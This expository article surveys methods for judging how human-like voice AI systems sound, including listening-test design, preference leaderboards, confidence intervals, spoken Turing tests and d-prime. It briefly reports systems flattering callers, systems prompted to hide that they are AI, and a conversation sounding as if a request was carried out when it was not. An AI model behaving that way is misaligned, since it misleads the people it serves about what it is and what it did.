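It is safer to draw clips at random from each system's calls, in equal numbers, because people who pick clips by hand tend to choose interesting ones. A study of one kind of event may instead use only clips that contain it. *DiffuPlex* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up full-duplex models, used clips in which the user interrupts the assistant, so its scores mostly measure how a system handles interruptions. Raters had to play each recording to the end before submitting a rating.

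The result may depend on how much of the conversation listeners hear before the part they judge. *Crossing the uncanny valley of conversational voice* (Iribe and Kumar, 2025) reports a test of this by Sesame, a company that makes voice companions. Eighty paid listeners each judged about 15 pairs of clips, marking their preference on a seven-point scale. Each pair contained a recording of a person and one of the company's model speaking the same line. Listeners had no clear preference when they heard the lines alone, but they consistently favoured the human recordings after hearing the preceding 90 seconds of conversation.

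Iribe and Kumar's explanation is plausible. A sentence can be spoken in many acceptable ways, but only some of them suit what has just been said. "You can pick it up on Thursday" can sound cheerful after a routine enquiry but should sound apologetic after a complaint. A listener who has not heard the complaint cannot tell that the cheerful tone is wrong.

The question also changed when context was added. Listeners without context chose the clip that "feels more like human speech", while listeners with context chose the "more appropriate continuation of the conversation". The model might have lost because of the added context, the new question, or both. Asking listeners both questions, with and without context, would have separated these effects. The study is therefore good evidence that a tie on isolated sentences can hide a difference, but weaker evidence about what causes that difference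 to appear.

Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, cite earlier work in which the same audio received different scores depending on whether raters heard it alone, in a paragraph or in a dialogue. The scores from these settings did not necessarily correlate. Evaluators who want to know how speech sounds in conversation should therefore have raters listen to conversations.

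### The question

Researchers have put very different questions to listeners under the name of naturalness:

- *TTSDS2* (2025) told listeners that some clips might be synthetic and others from audiobooks, and that naturalness included whether the speech seemed to come from a real person.
- *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) asks how natural the speech sounds, as if from a native speaker, "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations". Its five points run from "Bad" to "Excellent".
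- *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* (2026) used a scale from "not natural at all" to "indistinguishable to humans".

A clear, pleasant but plainly synthetic voice could score a 5 if 5 is labelled "Excellent", but would score lower if 5 is labelled "indistinguishable from a person". Telling listeners to ignore errors may not work, given the Max Planck finding that people asked about a voice still judge the words.

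The preamble to a test can also mislead listeners. Cooper and Yamagishi told their listeners that every voice was computer-generated, but in the smallest of their tests, 5 of the 11 "systems" were recordings of people. Listeners who believed the preamble would have rated those recordings as unusually good synthetic speech.

Evaluators of conversations also need to know whose performance to score. *Conversational Speech Naturalness Predictor* collected two ratings for many of its recordings, one for the whole conversation and one for the system's side. Raters heard both sides for each rating, because judging a reply's timing requires hearing what it replies to. In the bicycle call, the caller's long search for a name might lower the rating for the whole conversation but should not affect the system's rating.

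*DiffuPlex* told its evaluators that when the user interrupts, the assistant should stop, listen and then respond. The evaluators also heard a sample of the user's voice so that they could tell the speakers apart. Such instructions probably make ratings more consistent, but they have evaluators check whether the assistant obeys a rule, and real people don't always stop when someone interrupts them. A system that yielded instantly every time could get full marks yet be less human-like than one that finished its word.

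Evaluators usually learn more by asking about each aspect separately than by asking one overall question. Hume collected 48,000 ratings of speech-to-speech systems and 785,000 of text-to-speech systems for a benchmark described in Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* (2026). No text-to-speech system ranked in the top five in all eight groups of abilities. Hume sells voice evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in detailed tests.

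### Real people among the clips

A system's score means little without the score that real people get in the same test. In *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), 15 native speakers of Japanese rated the naturalness of 656 samples from 1 to 5. Some samples were unaltered human speech, and others had added noise, distortion or altered prosody. The unaltered speech scored only 3.49.

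A system that scored 3.6 in that test would have beaten the people. If staff at the bicycle shop score 4.6 in another test, a system that scores 4.2 there falls short of them, even though 4.2 is higher than 3.6.

The human clips should resemble the machine's in everything but the speaker. For the shop, that means recordings of staff taking the same kinds of call, over the same telephone line and at the same loudness. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* that naturalness ratings are affected by loudness and by how much a listener likes the speaker. If the shop compares one likeable mechanic with one synthetic voice, it can't tell whether a difference in ratings comes from likeability or humanness, so it needs several mechanics and several synthetic voices.

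### Order and screening

Listeners tire, learn and compare each clip with the one before, so each should hear the clips in a different random order. The systems' names should also be hidden. People who talk to the systems themselves can hold only a few conversations, so it is better to balance the order deliberately. In *A Multi-Level Multimodal Dialogue System for Humanoid Robots* (2026), participants practised for interviews with two systems, filled in a questionnaire after each and then chose the one they preferred. The researchers varied which system came first. The first round used one topic for everyone and the second round used another, so an easier second topic would have helped both systems equally.

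Some listeners, particularly paid ones online, give ratings without listening properly. Svikhnushina and Pu rejected 244 of 964 assignments, about a quarter, because the workers went too fast or contradicted themselves. *A Dataset for Automatic Assessment of TTS Quality in Spanish* (2025) had participants calibrate their volume, excluded ratings submitted too quickly for the clip's length, and removed participants who gave a human voice the same score as a deliberately degraded synthetic one.

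That last check is safe because anyone paying attention can hear the difference. Excluding everyone who rated a good synthetic voice as highly as a human one would bias the results, because it would remove the listeners who found the system human-like. Researchers should set the rules for excluding people before anyone sees the scores.

*PashtoTTS-Bench* aims for 16 listeners and treats 12 as the minimum for a pilot. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a reanalysis of a 2013 speech synthesis contest in which the pattern of significant differences stabilized only at 30 listeners.

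### How the company a system keeps changes its score

Listeners tend to use the whole rating scale, even when all the clips are good, so they give low marks to the least good ones. Researchers call this range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi measured it with recordings that listeners had already rated in one large test, from 187 sources, including a few humans. They kept roughly the best half, had new listeners rate those, and repeated this with smaller and smaller sets until 11 sources remained.

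No clip from those 11 had received the lowest mark in the original test, but many did when listeners heard only those 11. One system's score fell by 1.28 points on the five-point scale, even though its recordings were the same. High marks were still more common than low ones, so listeners did keep some sense of absolute quality.

The narrow test also found more differences between systems than the wide one did. Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven sources, 2 showed a statistically significant difference in the original ratings and 25 did in the new ones. When a test includes poor systems, all the good ones score near the top of the scale, which is a ceiling effect. Removing the poor systems spreads out the scores of the good ones, but it also makes small differences look large.

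The same bias may have affected published scores over time. Tacotron 2, a Google speech synthesizer, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 one. Cooper and Yamagishi caution that the decline isn't proof of the bias, because the three tests differed in listeners, sentences and much else. But a decline is what one would expect if listeners were comparing Tacotron 2 with increasingly better systems.

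For this reason, Cooper and colleagues advise against comparing mean opinion scores from different tests. Finding out whether a new system beats an old one requires putting both in the same test. They also describe the usual test of single sentences as saturated, meaning that it no longer reliably distinguishes between good systems.

Averages can also hide very bad calls. If system A gets a 3 for every call, and system B gets a 5 for half its calls and a 1 for the rest, both average 3.0. Histograms show the difference. Cooper and colleagues also recommend rank-based tests, which do not assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 4 to 5.

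### Asking which of two is better

Side-by-side comparison avoids the drifting scale. Listeners hear two versions and choose one, and Cooper and colleagues note that this can reveal finer differences than ratings can. But the choices don't show how good either system is in absolute terms, since the better of two bad systems can win by as wide a margin as the better of two good ones. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 21 for 7 systems to 210 for 21 systems.

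To compare many systems, researchers usually collect some votes for each pair and fit a strength score for each system, so that the difference between two scores predicts how the votes split. Rating sites express these scores in Elo points, borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a system with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

Two such sites compare speech-to-speech systems, and they differ in what they let people judge. Scale AI, a data company, runs one inside a chat application, where users occasionally get two spoken replies to something they have just said and choose between them (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Voice Showdown*). The designers pair voices of the same gender and give the user's current system an unfamiliar voice so that the user can't recognise it. They also hold back both replies until both systems are ready, which makes the comparison of words and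 voice fairer but means that users can't vote against a system for being slow.

In the other, Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026), paid and screened participants hold live conversations about the same task, such as ordering a takeaway, with two unidentified systems and then choose the one they prefer. Delays are part of the experience being judged here, and participants generally preferred systems that began speaking sooner. The most preferred system started its replies after 0.96 seconds and the least preferred after 1.54 seconds.

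The two sites rank a pair of OpenAI models in opposite order. Gosai and colleagues put GPT Realtime 1.5 at 920 points and its predecessor, GPT Realtime, at 962. On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the newer model has 1,000 points and the August 2025 version of GPT Realtime has 944. The stated margins of error don't easily explain either gap.

The test conditions differ enough to explain the different results. More than a third of Scale's comparisons are in languages other than English, and many recordings are short or noisy. The newer model often misheard them or replied in the wrong language. Artificial Analysis gave people set tasks and whole conversations. Like a mean opinion score, a preference score therefore depends on the users and situations that produced it.

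People may also prefer a system that is worse at completing tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on its minimal setting, led the Artificial Analysis preference ranking with 1,046 points but completed only 74.6% of the tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% but had 908 points, which means it would lose about 69% of comparisons with Gemini. A conversation can sound as if the system has carried out a request when it has not, as Artificial Analysis points out, so participants may not hold the failure against it.

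Neither site provides much information about full-duplex systems yet. In September 2026, the 21 entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard did not include GPT-Live, Moshi or PersonaPlex. Gosai and colleagues plan to cover full-duplex conversation but argue that side-by-side votes cannot capture interruptions and overlapping speech, which arise from what both speakers do.

Independent studies with participants are scarce. *Talking Turns* (2025) recorded 11 people, mostly the researchers and their colleagues, talking to Moshi for about four hours in total and to a cascaded system for three and a half. The researchers made the recordings to analyse turn-taking, so the study does not show how human-like the participants found Moshi.

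### How much 200 judgments are worth

Suppose the bicycle shop compares two systems, and 120 of 200 judgments favour system A. That is 60%, but another 200 judgments would give a somewhat different figure. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 53% to 67%. It excludes 50%, so system A seems to be ahead.

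The formula assumes 200 independent judgments. If 20 listeners gave ten each, the judgments are not independent, because a listener who dislikes system B's accent will vote against it repeatedly. In the extreme case, each listener votes the same way all ten times, and the shop has learned only that 12 of 20 people prefer A.

To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of judgments by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of judgments per listener and *ρ* is the correlation between judgments by the same listener. Putting the reduced number into the Wilson formula gives approximate intervals:

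| Correlation (*ρ*) | Equivalent independent judgments | 95% interval for system A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 53.1% to 66.5% |
| 0.1 | 105 | 50.4% to 68.8% |
| 0.2 | 71 | 48.4% to 70.6% |
| 1 | 20 | 38.7% to 78.1% |

A correlation of 0.2 is enough to bring 50% back inside the interval, so the shop can no longer be confident that A is ahead. Hiring 100 listeners to give two judgments each would help far more than asking the same 20 people for more judgments. With 100 listeners and the same correlation, the interval would be about 52% to 67%.

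Repeated clips cause the same problem. If all 20 listeners heard the same ten pairs of calls, a slammed door in one call could sway 20 votes. *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) dealt with this problem in an automatic test that took several moments from each conversation. It computed its intervals by repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. For the shop, a program could draw whole listeners in the same way. When both listeners and clips repeat, it is better to use a statistical model that accounts separately for variation among listeners and among clips.

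Repeated ratings by the same listeners may have inflated the number of significant differences that Cooper and Yamagishi found, which was 25. Their significance test treats ratings as independent, but in the smallest new test, 24 listeners rated each source 16 times. In the original test, 304 listeners each rated a source once. Repeated ratings don't explain the large fall in some scores as easily.

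### OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Live with its predecessor

OpenAI compared GPT-Live with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. The comparison covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and how natural the interaction felt. GPT-Live-1 won 75.7% of the time and GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2%.

The ten-minute length is a strength because it gives users time to pause and think, change the subject, and notice whether a repeated "mhmm" is still pleasant. Three-quarters of the prompts in Scale's comparisons last less than 20 seconds, which is too short for a habit of interrupting to become annoying.

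Cooper and colleagues list what a report of a listening test should include, such as the numbers of listeners and samples, the question and the statistical test. OpenAI's announcement does not give these details for GPT-Live. It also does not explain what "matched" means, whether the raters held the conversations or listened to recordings, how OpenAI treated ties, or what the results were for each aspect. OpenAI's September release for developers added benchmark results and customers' statements but no new listener data.

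The missing sample size probably doesn't invalidate the result. Even 28 wins in 37 independent comparisons (75.7%) would give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 87%. Unless the sample was tiny or a few people supplied most of the votes, raters did prefer GPT-Live-1. It is harder to know how far the result applies to other people and conversations.

A larger gap is that nobody in the comparison talked to a person. GPT-Live-1 could win three-quarters of the votes and still be far from human conversation if Advanced Voice Mode was even further from it. It could also win for reasons unrelated to human-likeness, such as patience or a pleasant voice.

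People can prefer replies that are less human-like. Gosai and colleagues found that users favour longer, more detailed replies. Bastani and Modarressi compared the replies of six systems with what a person had said at the same point in a real conversation, and the systems typically talked for 1.4 to 7.8 times as long. Training a system to win votes might therefore make it more long-winded and less like a person.

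Participants may also give high ratings to a system that doesn't converse like a person. In a pilot for *ESPnet-SDS* (2025), a toolkit for building and testing spoken systems, four researchers and colleagues talked to a cascaded system and judged about 76% of its outputs "very natural". But the system left longer gaps than people do, spoke at 139 words a minute against 205 for people, and gave no backchannels. The participants were presumably judging each reply on its own, and most of the replies were fine.

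OpenAI could have made its comparison a test of human-likeness by having people take the AI's place in some of the same conversations, over the same audio connection, and asking raters which partner behaved more like a person. Sesame's study included a similar human comparison, but only for single lines. Asking raters whether the partner was human would be a different test.

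## Asking listeners whether the speaker is human

Instead of using a rating scale, an evaluator can ask listeners whether the speaker was a person or a machine. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a human in conversation. Evaluators usually report the judged-human rate, the share of trials in which listeners say a given speaker is human. A rate of 30% is easier to interpret than a mean opinion score of 4.1, but it still depends on what the listeners heard, what they compared it with and how suspicious they were.

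### Three versions of the test

Live questioning is closest to what Turing proposed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a typed version by Jones and Bergen, in which an interrogator chats for five minutes with one human and one AI, then decides which is human. AI has already passed this version. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a persona.

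Spoken live tests are rarer. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people talked by video with an AI agent without being told it was one. Afterwards the researchers told them and asked how long they had taken to realize it. Some said less than ten seconds, mentioning lag or odd facial movements, and others had never realized. These answers need some caution, because people who have just learned the truth may believe they suspected it all along. The participants also had no reason to look for a machine, unlike an interrogator, whose task is to identify one.

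Alternatively, listeners can judge whether one of the speakers in a recorded conversation is human, though they can't ask the machine questions themselves. In the simplest version, listeners judge a synthetic voice reading a script. The bicycle shop could use this version to choose a voice, but would learn nothing about what the system says or when it speaks.

### A test of nine systems

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran what they describe as the first Turing test for speech-to-speech systems, using recorded conversations. In a studio, 28 people from 10 countries and regions talked to nine systems in Chinese or English. Each system heard the same opening lines, which came in three types:

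- The speaker stated an opinion, for example that morning showers make no sense, so that the system would reply as a person might.
- A facilitator first told the system to play a role, such as the speaker's mother, and not to mention its identity.
- The facilitator gave a role and the same instruction about identity, and also told the system to express itself in a more human-like way.

The full collection has 1,486 dialogues, totaling 17.7 hours of speech. In 669, a person talks to a system, and in 673, two people talk. For the other 144, two text-to-speech programs read both parts of a script in cloned voices. Some of the scripts were lightly edited human conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

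Most of the dialogues were used to train an automatic judge. The test set contained 430 dialogues, split about evenly among the three kinds. Listeners judged them in an online game with points and a leaderboard, deciding after each dialogue whether the second speaker was a human or a machine. By 15 September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgments.

| Second speaker | Judged human, English | Judged human, Chinese |
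|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 70% |
| Nari Dia (scripted) | 38% | not tested |
| Spark-TTS (scripted) | 26% | 37% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK Spark | not tested | 14% |

No system was judged human nearly as often as the people were, but the ranking of the systems is uncertain. Each system supplied only nine test dialogues per language, so one awkward recording could noticeably lower its score. The nine systems received roughly 1,000 judgments in total, or about 100 each. With that many judgments, GPT-4o's 23% in Chinese would have a 95% interval of about 16% to 32%, still far below the 70% for people.

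The 87% for people speaking English is uncertain because very few of the trials can have been in English. Listeners called people human in 70% of the Chinese trials, and the figure was still 70% when the English trials were included.

The scripted dialogues generally did better than the systems, even though they also used synthetic voices. Li and colleagues conclude that voice quality alone does not explain why the systems did worse. That seems right, though the scripted dialogues also had background sound from real recordings, which may have helped.

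Listeners who knew AI well were correct 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew it least. Brief practice may not close that gap. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short training session changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

### Eighteen ways to sound like a machine

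Li and colleagues drew up 18 dimensions of human-likeness to identify what revealed that the systems were machines. Five speech experts asked GPT-4o for features that distinguish people from machines, then refined the list using their own knowledge and published research.

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Meaning and language habits | Consistent memory, logical coherence, correct pronunciation, switching between languages, imprecision ("probably"), fillers ("um"), metaphor and implied meaning |
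| Delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress, non-verbal sounds that express emotion |
| Traces of a body | Breathing and mouth noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent |
| Mechanical persona | Flattery, written-style expression |
| Emotion | Emotion in the words, emotion in the voice |

Thirty-six graduate students in AI rated the second speaker in each dialogue from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like) on every dimension. A 3 meant that the dialogue gave no clear evidence either way.

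The systems scored near human levels on memory, coherence and pronunciation. They did much worse on prosody, with overly regular rhythm and weak or misplaced stress, and they rarely hedged, said "um" or audibly breathed. They expressed emotion weakly in their words and even more weakly in their voices. They also spoke too formally and agreed, thanked and apologized too much. For example, one system called a five-day trip to Korea an amazing, fantastic choice.

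A serious weakness of the ratings is that three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed them all and changed 29%, by about two points on average. Some of the original ratings were no doubt careless, but anyone who knows that a speaker is a machine can easily start to hear its stress patterns as mechanical. The experts changed 36% of the ratings for pronunciation, one of the systems' supposed strengths, more than for any other dimension.

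The broad pattern is still believable because listeners in another study made the same complaints without knowing whether the speaker was human. In *Audio Turing Test* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 857 native speakers of Chinese judged synthetic voices and explained each judgment. They objected to long sentences delivered word by word, and to emotion that was flat or did not suit the words.

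### Programs as judges

Li and colleagues also had nine general-purpose AI models judge the 430 test dialogues. The models averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for people. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63%. It would have scored 67% by always answering "machine", because the second speaker was a machine in two-thirds of the dialogues.

Most of the models leaned heavily toward one answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model correctly identified 96% of the human speakers but fewer than 1% of the scripted dialogues. Human listeners correctly identified 70% of the human speakers, 84% of the speech-to-speech systems and 64% of the scripted dialogues. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because they were instructed to decide from the sound of the voice, while people could also use the words.

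The researchers then trained their own judge, starting from Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that accepts audio. Qwen2.5-Omni was a poor judge by itself (42%), but it can turn a recording into a long list of numbers that reflects both the words and the delivery. A new layer converts this list into 18 scores, one for each dimension.

Ratings have an order (a 4 is closer to a 5 than a 2 is), so the layer treats each dimension as a continuous scale with four cut-points that divide it into five ratings. If *z* is the dialogue's score on a dimension and *cᵢ* is the *i*th cut-point, then:

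P(rating is *i* or lower) = 1 / (1 + e^(*z* − *cᵢ*))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-points for rhythm are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and a dialogue scores 1.0. The chance of a rating of 4 or lower is 62%, and the chance of 3 or lower is 38%. The chance of exactly 4 is the difference, 24%, and the chance of a 5 is the remaining 38%. Training adjusts the layer's scores and cut-points to make the ratings in the training data as probable as possible.

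A final layer multiplies each of the 18 scores by a weight, adds up the results and answers "human" or "machine". This makes the judge's decisions easy to inspect. In one example, it correctly identified a machine largely because of the machine's flattery and overly steady pronunciation.

At its best, the trained judge reached 96% accuracy overall and 93% on scripted dialogues, a type absent from its training. A version of the same design averaged 91% over five runs before the researchers tuned its settings. The judge reached only 88% when they trained it on the ratings from before the experts' changes. Those changes raised its accuracy on 64 telephone recordings of people from 63% to 98%.

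Programs that tell people from machines are normally trained with the true answers. But because of the experts' changes, the 18 scores don't purely reflect how the dialogues sounded to listeners.

The judge has also not been tested on a new speech-to-speech system. The extra datasets used to check it contained speech from either people or a speech synthesizer. In one error, it classified a machine as human largely because of the machine's consistent memory and correct pronunciation, which newer systems are likely to have. Anyone using it on GPT-Live should first compare its answers with those of listeners.

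### What the editing removed

Li and colleagues edited and selected their recordings to make the comparison fair, which limits what the result can show.

They equalized the gaps between turns so that network delays would not identify the systems. With equal gaps, the bicycle shop's system would sound as prompt as the staff even if it took three seconds to answer. The result therefore does not reflect how quickly the systems responded, and equalizing the gaps probably helped the slow ones.

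They also removed many human conversations with interruptions, because many of the systems could not yet interrupt or be interrupted as people can, and kept those in which both speakers contributed about equally. This selection may have lowered the people's scores, since people talking over each other is strong evidence of a human conversation. A full-duplex system would also get little credit in this test for handling interruptions and overlapping speech, the behavior that distinguishes it from other systems.

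The dialogues mostly lasted 20 to 60 seconds, and length had no significant effect on accuracy within that range. The near-human score for memory therefore covers only about a minute of conversation, and doesn't show whether a system would repeat itself or forget the caller's name after ten minutes.

Most of the prompts told the systems to hide that they were AIs, and the researchers discarded dialogues in which a system revealed it anyway. The rates therefore don't show how often an ordinary product, which might say that it is an AI, would pass for a person.

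Most of these choices helped the machines, so the finding that none of the nine came close to people in 2025 is fairly safe. But a few things could have worked against them. Some of the human dialogues came from older collections recorded in different rooms with different microphones, which attentive listeners might have noticed. The volunteers also knew they were talking to machines, which may have changed how they spoke.

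### Why 50% is the wrong pass mark

Li and colleagues treat a judged-human rate above 50% as a sign that listeners cannot tell a system from a person. This threshold works when listeners hear one human and one machine and must pick the human, because listeners who guessed would pick each one half the time. It does not work when listeners judge one speaker at a time, because a machine could pass with a rate of 55% even if the same listeners judged people to be human 87% of the time.

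D-prime (*d′*) measures how well listeners can tell recordings of people from recordings of a machine. It assumes that each recording gives the listener an impression of humanness that can be placed on a scale. These impressions vary from recording to recording and form two bell curves, one for people and one for the machine. The listener says "human" whenever the impression is above a personal cut-off. If the curves have the same width, *d′* is the distance between their peaks, in standard deviations.

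The two judged-human rates are enough to work this out. On a bell curve, 87% of the area lies above a point 1.13 standard deviations below the peak, so the cut-off must be 1.13 below the people's peak. For the machine, 55% of the area lies above the cut-off, which puts it 0.13 below the machine's peak. With *z* standing for this conversion from a rate to a distance:

*d′* = *z*(0.87) − *z*(0.55) = 1.13 − 0.13 = 1.00

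A *d′* of 0 means that listeners cannot distinguish the machine from the human. At a *d′* of 1.00, a listener who heard one recording of each would correctly pick the human about 76% of the time, even though the machine passed at 55%.

*d′* has the advantage of separating listeners' ability from their suspicion. Suppose news of a phone scam makes everyone more reluctant to say "human", and the rates drop to 65% for people and 27% for the machine. The machine's rate has halved, so the machine now fails the test, but *d′* is still 1.0.

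The table applies this to real and invented cases. The case of StyleTTS2, a speech synthesizer, comes from *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025), and the voice clones come from the study by Lavan and colleagues.

| Machine | People judged human | Machine judged human | Above 50%? | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K1.5, English | 87% | 31% | No | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 70% | 23% | No | 1.3 |
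| Invented system | 87% | 55% | Yes | 1.0 |
| StyleTTS2 | 78% | 61% | Yes | 0.5 |
| Voice clones | 62% | 58% | Yes | 0.1 |
| Second invented system | 45% | 45% | No | 0.0 |

Kimi is judged human more often than GPT-4o, but its rate is further from that of people speaking its own language. The last machine fails even though nobody can distinguish it from a person. Such a low rate for people is plausible, since judges in Kyoto said "human" only 53% of the time when a hidden operator was speaking through the robot.

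An evaluator using *d′* still has to decide how small a difference is acceptable. Lavan and colleagues tested the same clones twice, with 50 listeners each time. The first test gave a *d′* of 0.10, which was not statistically significant, and the second gave 0.13, which was. Judged by significance alone, the clones would have passed the first test and failed the second, although *d′* barely changed. It is better to choose a maximum acceptable *d′* beforehand and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

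### Telling synthetic voices from real ones

Listeners find single sentences from the best synthetic voices very hard to recognize as synthetic. Lavan and colleagues used 40 human voices reading sentences from a standard passage. In one experiment, listeners heard them alongside clones of the same speakers made with ElevenLabs software, and in another, alongside generic ElevenLabs voices that did not copy anyone. The average *d′* was 0.10 for the clones and 1.30 for the generic voices.

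The human recordings were identical in both experiments, yet listeners called them human 62% of the time when they were mixed with clones and 81% when they were mixed with generic voices. Convincing clones probably made listeners doubt the real people too. In a third experiment with all three types, listeners judged people human 72% of the time, clones 70% and generic voices 39%. A judged-human rate therefore depends on the other voices in the test, much as mean opinion scores do.

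*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used a much larger set of 220 speakers, also cloned with ElevenLabs. Its 300 listeners correctly identified 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones. These rates give a *d′* of about 0.7, so the listeners did better than those in the clone experiment by Lavan and colleagues but still made many mistakes.

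Varadhan and colleagues had 135 Americans judge seven speech synthesizers. Listeners judged recordings of actors speaking in a lively, conversational style to be human 71% of the time. Two commercial systems scored about the same, PlayHT at 71% and ElevenLabs at 70%, while the best system with freely available code reached 50%.

The same recordings also show that a quality rating can be a misleading measure of whether listeners think a speaker is human. On a 100-point quality scale, the synthesizer XTTS scored 76.6 and the real people scored 74.8. When asked directly, listeners judged XTTS human 42% of the time and the people 71%. They apparently liked how XTTS sounded but often recognized it as synthetic.

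*Audio Turing Test* gives listeners three answers instead of two: "human" (1 point), "unclear" (0.5) and "machine" (0). The best of five systems, ByteDance's Seed-TTS, averaged about 0.4. That could mean that 40% of answers were "human" and the rest "machine", or that 80% were "unclear" and the rest "machine", so the score is not the share of listeners who judged the speech human. Wang and colleagues also chose difficult texts, including classical poetry and characters with several pronunciations. They included human recordings to screen out inattentive listeners, but did not report a human score to compare with the 0.4.

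### Newer systems

Li and colleagues tested systems from 2024 and 2025, before GPT-Live. Later studies cover parts of the question, but none of those described here had listeners judge whether GPT-Live is human.

The study most relevant to the bicycle shop is Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*. They took replies that actors had improvised as customer-service staff and had six commercial synthesizers speak the same words. Over a simulated telephone line, 99 listeners heard what the caller had just said, then the actor's reply and a synthetic one. When asked which reply sounded more like a real person, they chose the synthetic one 19% of the time, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.2.

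Another 100 listeners heard the same pairs but chose whom they would rather talk to. They picked the synthetic voice 36% of the time overall, but they picked the most popular system, Cartesia, 49% of the time, about as often as the actors.

These synthesizers received only the text of the reply and no information about the call. A speech-to-speech system that heard the caller might deliver the reply better, but it would also have to decide what to say.

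Results can vary a lot with the recordings used. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, played real clips from meetings alongside cloned versions and asked listeners which was real. Listeners chose clones made by the recent Qwen3-TTS 27% or 36% of the time, depending on the cloning method, but chose those made by an older system, F5-TTS, only 1% of the time. F5-TTS reached 50% in the test by Varadhan and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that real meeting recordings contain background voices and room noise, which all the listeners mentioned as clues. The exact percentages are not very reliable because there were only three listeners.

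Baroudi and colleagues also gave the same pairs to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which mistook Qwen3-TTS for the real clip only 11% or 12% of the time. General models may have become much better judges since 2025. But the published rates use only the trials in which the real clip came first, so a model that usually called the second clip synthetic would also have scored well.

For *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), 130 native Hindi speakers compared a full-duplex system's continuations of a conversation with human ones. Two-thirds of the 2,125 comparisons were ties, and average naturalness was 4.10 for the system and 4.55 for people. The paper takes the ties to mean that listeners often could not tell the two apart. But a listener can find two continuations equally good and still know which is the machine's, so asking listeners directly whether each speaker was human would have given better evidence.

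A high score from an automatic judge is even weaker evidence. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) lists Audio Turing Test scores of 0.483 for Fish Audio's synthesizer and 0.387 for MiniMax-Speech. A program produced the first score, but the second is identical to the one Wang and colleagues obtained from human listeners. The two are not comparable, because the program had ranked about a third of all pairs of voices differently from the listeners.

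### Why a voice can pass where a conversation fails

Cloned voices matched people in some tests, but whole systems fell far short in the test by Li and colleagues. Later improvements in voice technology can't explain the gap, because the clones in the study by Lavan and colleagues date from October 2024, before most of the systems came out.

One reason is that a short sentence gives listeners little evidence to judge by. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech, 77% for unscripted speech, and 83% when the speaker read out a question and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of scripting.

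Reading aloud also removes many of the signs of a real person. Every listener in that study correctly identified the same six clips, all of which were real. Five of the six were unscripted, with background noise, mouth clicks and the odd "um". Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from their recordings, which made the comparison of voices fairer but took away clues that a caller would normally hear.

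With a script, the system also doesn't have to decide what to say. A voice clone reading "The brakes are done" can't flatter the caller or lapse into formal prose. In conversation, a system has to choose its words and a tone that suits the previous turn. Sesame's voice lost to human speakers on tone once listeners had heard the context.

Listeners may need only one obvious slip to tell that a speaker is a machine, so small weaknesses can add up. Suppose a system's words, voice, timing, emotional fit and manner are each free of obvious slips in 80% of calls. If the slips are independent, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of calls will be free of them in all five respects.

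## Measuring how long replies take

Li and colleagues gave every reply in their listening test the same gap, so the test could not measure how humanlike the systems' timing was. A program can measure timing directly from a recording, without a panel of listeners. The result depends on where the evaluator records the call, what counts as the end of a turn or the start of a reply, and which replies go into the average, so two careful evaluators can get figures for the same system that differ by nearly a second.

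### From a recording to a number

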